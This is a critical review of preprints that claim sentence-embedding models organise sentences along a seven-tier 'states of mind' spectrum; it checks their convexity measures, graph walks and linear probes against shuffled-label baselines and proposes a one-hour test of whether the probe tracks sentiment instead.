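To test whether a tier forms a region, the preprint checks how much of the shortest path between two sentences from the tier stays inside it. The measure it cites, from *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), excludes the two endpoints and scores directly linked pairs as 1. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) gives the chance level as 1/c for c equally large classes, which is 0.14 for seven tiers.

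By that standard, even the weakest tier looks impressive. In BGE with thirty neighbours, Growth scores 0.778. But the preprint also reports how often a path stays completely inside its tier, which for Growth is 0.345. The average score of the other paths is therefore

(0.778 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.66

Most paths in such a dense graph have just two links, and so pass through three sentences. If the middle one is in another tier, the path scores 0 without its endpoints, but 2/3 with them. The same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.67 for all seven tiers, so the study almost certainly counted the endpoints, which are always in the right tier. With shuffled labels, a two-link path would then score

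(1 + 1/7 + 1) / 3 = 0.71

and 0.778 is hardly better than that.

The share of paths that stay completely inside doesn't have this problem. It is 0.849 for Collapse and 0.844 for Unity, far above the level with shuffled labels, so the claim about the top and bottom tiers still holds. The contrast with the middle is less clear. Activation, which ought to be part of the corridor, scores 0.769 in BGE, higher than Striving or Clarity, though it is weaker in the other three models.

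### Walks that climb towards Unity

The guided walks start in the low tiers. To guide them, the study trains a regression to predict the scores from the embeddings. At each step, the walk can only move to a neighbour with a higher predicted score, and it favours neighbours according to

U = λ₁ × similarity + λ₂Δ − λ₃Δ²

where Δ is the gain in predicted score and the λs are fixed weights. Unity has the highest scores, so a walk that can only go up will tend to end there.

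The route through the middle tiers is also partly built in. Ignoring similarity, U is highest when

Δ = λ₂ / (2λ₃)

so the walk prefers steps of a certain size. If that size were one point (an invented figure), a walk from −4.5 to 4.5 would take about nine steps and could hardly avoid the middle of the scale. The preprint openly says that it included the last term to stop walks from jumping over intermediate regions.

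Shuffling the scores, refitting the regression and rerunning the walks would show how much of the result comes from the procedure itself. It might be a lot, because BGE's vectors have 1,024 numbers, probably more than there are sentences, and a lightly regularized regression could then fit even meaningless scores closely. The walks would climb towards whichever sentences happened to get high scores.

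### The walk without guidance

The unguided walk always moves to the most similar neighbour it hasn't visited, and stops at Unity or at the step limit. Every walk reached Unity, after an average of 48.5 steps in BGE and 55.4 in Qwen. In BGE, 98.5% of walks passed through Activation on the way and 95.8% through Growth.

Here, too, shuffled labels would give almost the same success rate. If a random seventh of the sentences had the label "Unity", each new sentence would have about a one-in-seven chance of ending the walk. The probability of a 50-step walk missing Unity would be about (6/7)⁵⁰, which is less than 1 in 2,000.

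The passage rates have the same weakness. A long walk that ignored tiers would visit each of the other six about equally often, so it would almost never miss Activation. The chance of missing it in 48 steps is (5/6)⁴⁸, or about 0.02%. "Corridor" therefore has to mean more than a high passage rate, for example that walks tend to enter the tiers in order.

The length of the walks is more informative. With shuffled labels, a walk would reach "Unity" after about seven steps. The real walks took about seven times as long, as expected if low-tier sentences were clustered together and the walk had to go through many of them before leaving. This again supports the clustering, but not an upward path.

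The walks should also be run in reverse, from Unity until they reach Collapse. If they succeed just as reliably, the upward direction comes only from the choice of start and end points. The preprint describes the perfect success rate as a sign that the graph is connected, which is the more accurate interpretation.

Getting identical results with 15 and 30 neighbours is a weak robustness check for this walk, because the most similar unvisited sentence is the same in both graphs unless the walk has already visited all 15 of the closest ones.

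### What is the probe reading?

A linear probe predicts a sentence's score with an R² of 0.64 in MiniLM, 0.74 in MPNet, 0.76 in Qwen and 0.78 in BGE. To test whether this information lies along one direction, the study removed the direction the probe had learned. In BGE, this lowered R² from 0.784 to 0.636. Removing a direction learned from permuted labels left it at 0.784.

This control rules out very little. An arbitrary direction in 1,024 dimensions typically contains about a thousandth of the variance, so we'd expect removing it to have little effect. A fairer comparison would remove a direction with as much variance as the real one, or one that separates pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones. About four-fifths of the predictable variation remains after the main direction is removed, so the score isn't confined to a single axis.

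A bigger concern is that the probe may not measure anything that deserves the name "consciousness spectrum". The low tiers are mostly unpleasant and the high tiers mostly pleasant, so the probe could be separating them largely by sentiment. It could also be using vocabulary and grammar. "Tao", "God" and "bliss" all appear in the Unity examples. In one sample walk that the preprint prints in full, all eleven sentences from the bottom three tiers contain "I" or "me", but none of the four from Unity does.

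Some sentences are also near-paraphrases. Four of the Growth examples are about admitting ignorance, including "I am comfortable saying I don't know", and all four score 0.96 or 0.97. If some of them are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can do well on the test just by detecting the theme. Keeping each theme on one side of the split would prevent this.

### The companion study

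A companion preprint by the same author, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025), is more informative about vocabulary. It used 636 sentences with the same seven tiers. Its word-count baseline, which gives more weight to rarer words and word pairs, reached an R² of 0.444. The four sentence encoders scored 0.634 to 0.791, closing between 34% and 62% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

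However, the baseline may not belong to the same sentences. R² and the mean squared error (MSE) together reveal how much the scores vary:

variance = MSE / (1 − R²)

For BGE this gives a variance of 1.762 / 0.209, or 8.4, and the other encoders give about the same value. For the word counts it gives 5.296 / 0.556, or 9.5. An earlier version of the companion has the same baseline figures, and its encoder results also imply a variance of about 9.5. The newer version probably kept the old baseline after the sentences changed. This is an easy mistake to make, and a rerun might well give a similar number. The June preprint's results also imply a variance of 8.4, so it probably used much the same sentences as the newer version and needs the same rerun.

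The two preprints report different effects from removing one direction from BGE. R² fell to 0.636 in June's preprint but to 0.499 in the companion, though it started at almost the same level in both. Some detail of the procedure, perhaps the strength of the regression's penalty, must make a large difference, and a reader would need the code to identify it.

The companion also includes a test on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This matters because sentence encoders don't write text, so they have no behaviour to guide. Zhao trained a probe on the chat model's layer 24 activations and got an R² of 0.781. That figure is probably somewhat high, because Zhao chose the layer that best reflected the tiers in a preliminary search. The result suggests that a chat model's activations contain the same information, but whether the model uses it when writing an answer is still untested.

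Later versions of the companion are more cautiously worded. The title now has "states of mind" in place of "cognitive states", and the abstract includes a disclaimer that the labels aren't a clinical or diagnostic measure. According to an earlier version, a single person annotated all the sentences. Nobody else appears to have published a critique or replication of either preprint.

### A one-hour test

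The most useful hour would test whether the probe follows the tiers or just follows sentiment. In the original sentences the two mostly rise together, so the reader has to write some in which they don't:

1. Write 20 pleasant sentences that belong in low tiers, such as "Humiliating my rival was the best part of my week", and 20 painful ones that belong in high tiers, such as "Losing her taught me how much we all need one another". Avoid religious words, and use "I" or "me" equally often in both groups.
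2. Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the probe's scores to assign the tiers, and replace any sentence that the colleague puts at the wrong end.
3. Train the probe on the original sentences, using BGE. If they aren't available, the preprint prints more than a hundred with their scores, which is enough for a rough version.
4. Score the new sentences, and find how often a painful high-tier sentence scores above a pleasant low-tier one.

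This last number is an AUROC. If the probe follows the tiers, it should be well above 0.5, and if it follows sentiment, well below. With 20 sentences in each group, the standard error when the probe can't tell them apart is

√((20 + 20 + 1) / (12 × 20 × 20)) = 0.09

so anything between about 0.32 and 0.68 would be inconclusive. Writing the sentences might take half an hour, and the colleague's check and the probe another quarter. The remaining time is enough to rerun the word-count baseline and repeat the unguided walks with shuffled labels and in reverse.

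A result above 0.68 would rule out plain sentiment, but the probe might still be detecting something else, such as how abstract a sentence is. A result below 0.32 would be harder to dismiss, because the probe would be ranking the new sentences in the wrong order.

### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| These four encoders place sentences from the same or neighbouring tiers close together | Rely on, for these sentences | Failure on sentences by other writers |
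| The top and bottom tiers form regions | Note | Scores without endpoints, compared with shuffled labels |
| The order reflects a spectrum of states, not just sentiment or vocabulary | Test, if a project needs it; otherwise note | The one-hour test |
| Long graph distances reveal a curved surface | Set aside | A clear difference from matched random vectors |
| Upward navigability is intrinsic to the embeddings | Set aside | Upward walks that clearly differ from reversed and shuffled ones |
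| Activation and Growth form a corridor | Note | Walks that enter the tiers in order more often than chance |
| The structure helps to guide or align chat models | Set aside | An intervention that changes a chat model's answers as predicted |

The last claim fails the deletion test from the previous section, but the clustering result doesn't depend on it.

Most alignment researchers would end this triage after ten minutes. They could note the clustering result and the question about sentiment, then move on, since neither would change their work. A team that wanted to use such a score to spot distress in users' messages would have reason to spend the hour. If the probe passed, the team should then collect real messages, have several people label them, and replicate the result on those messages before relying on it.
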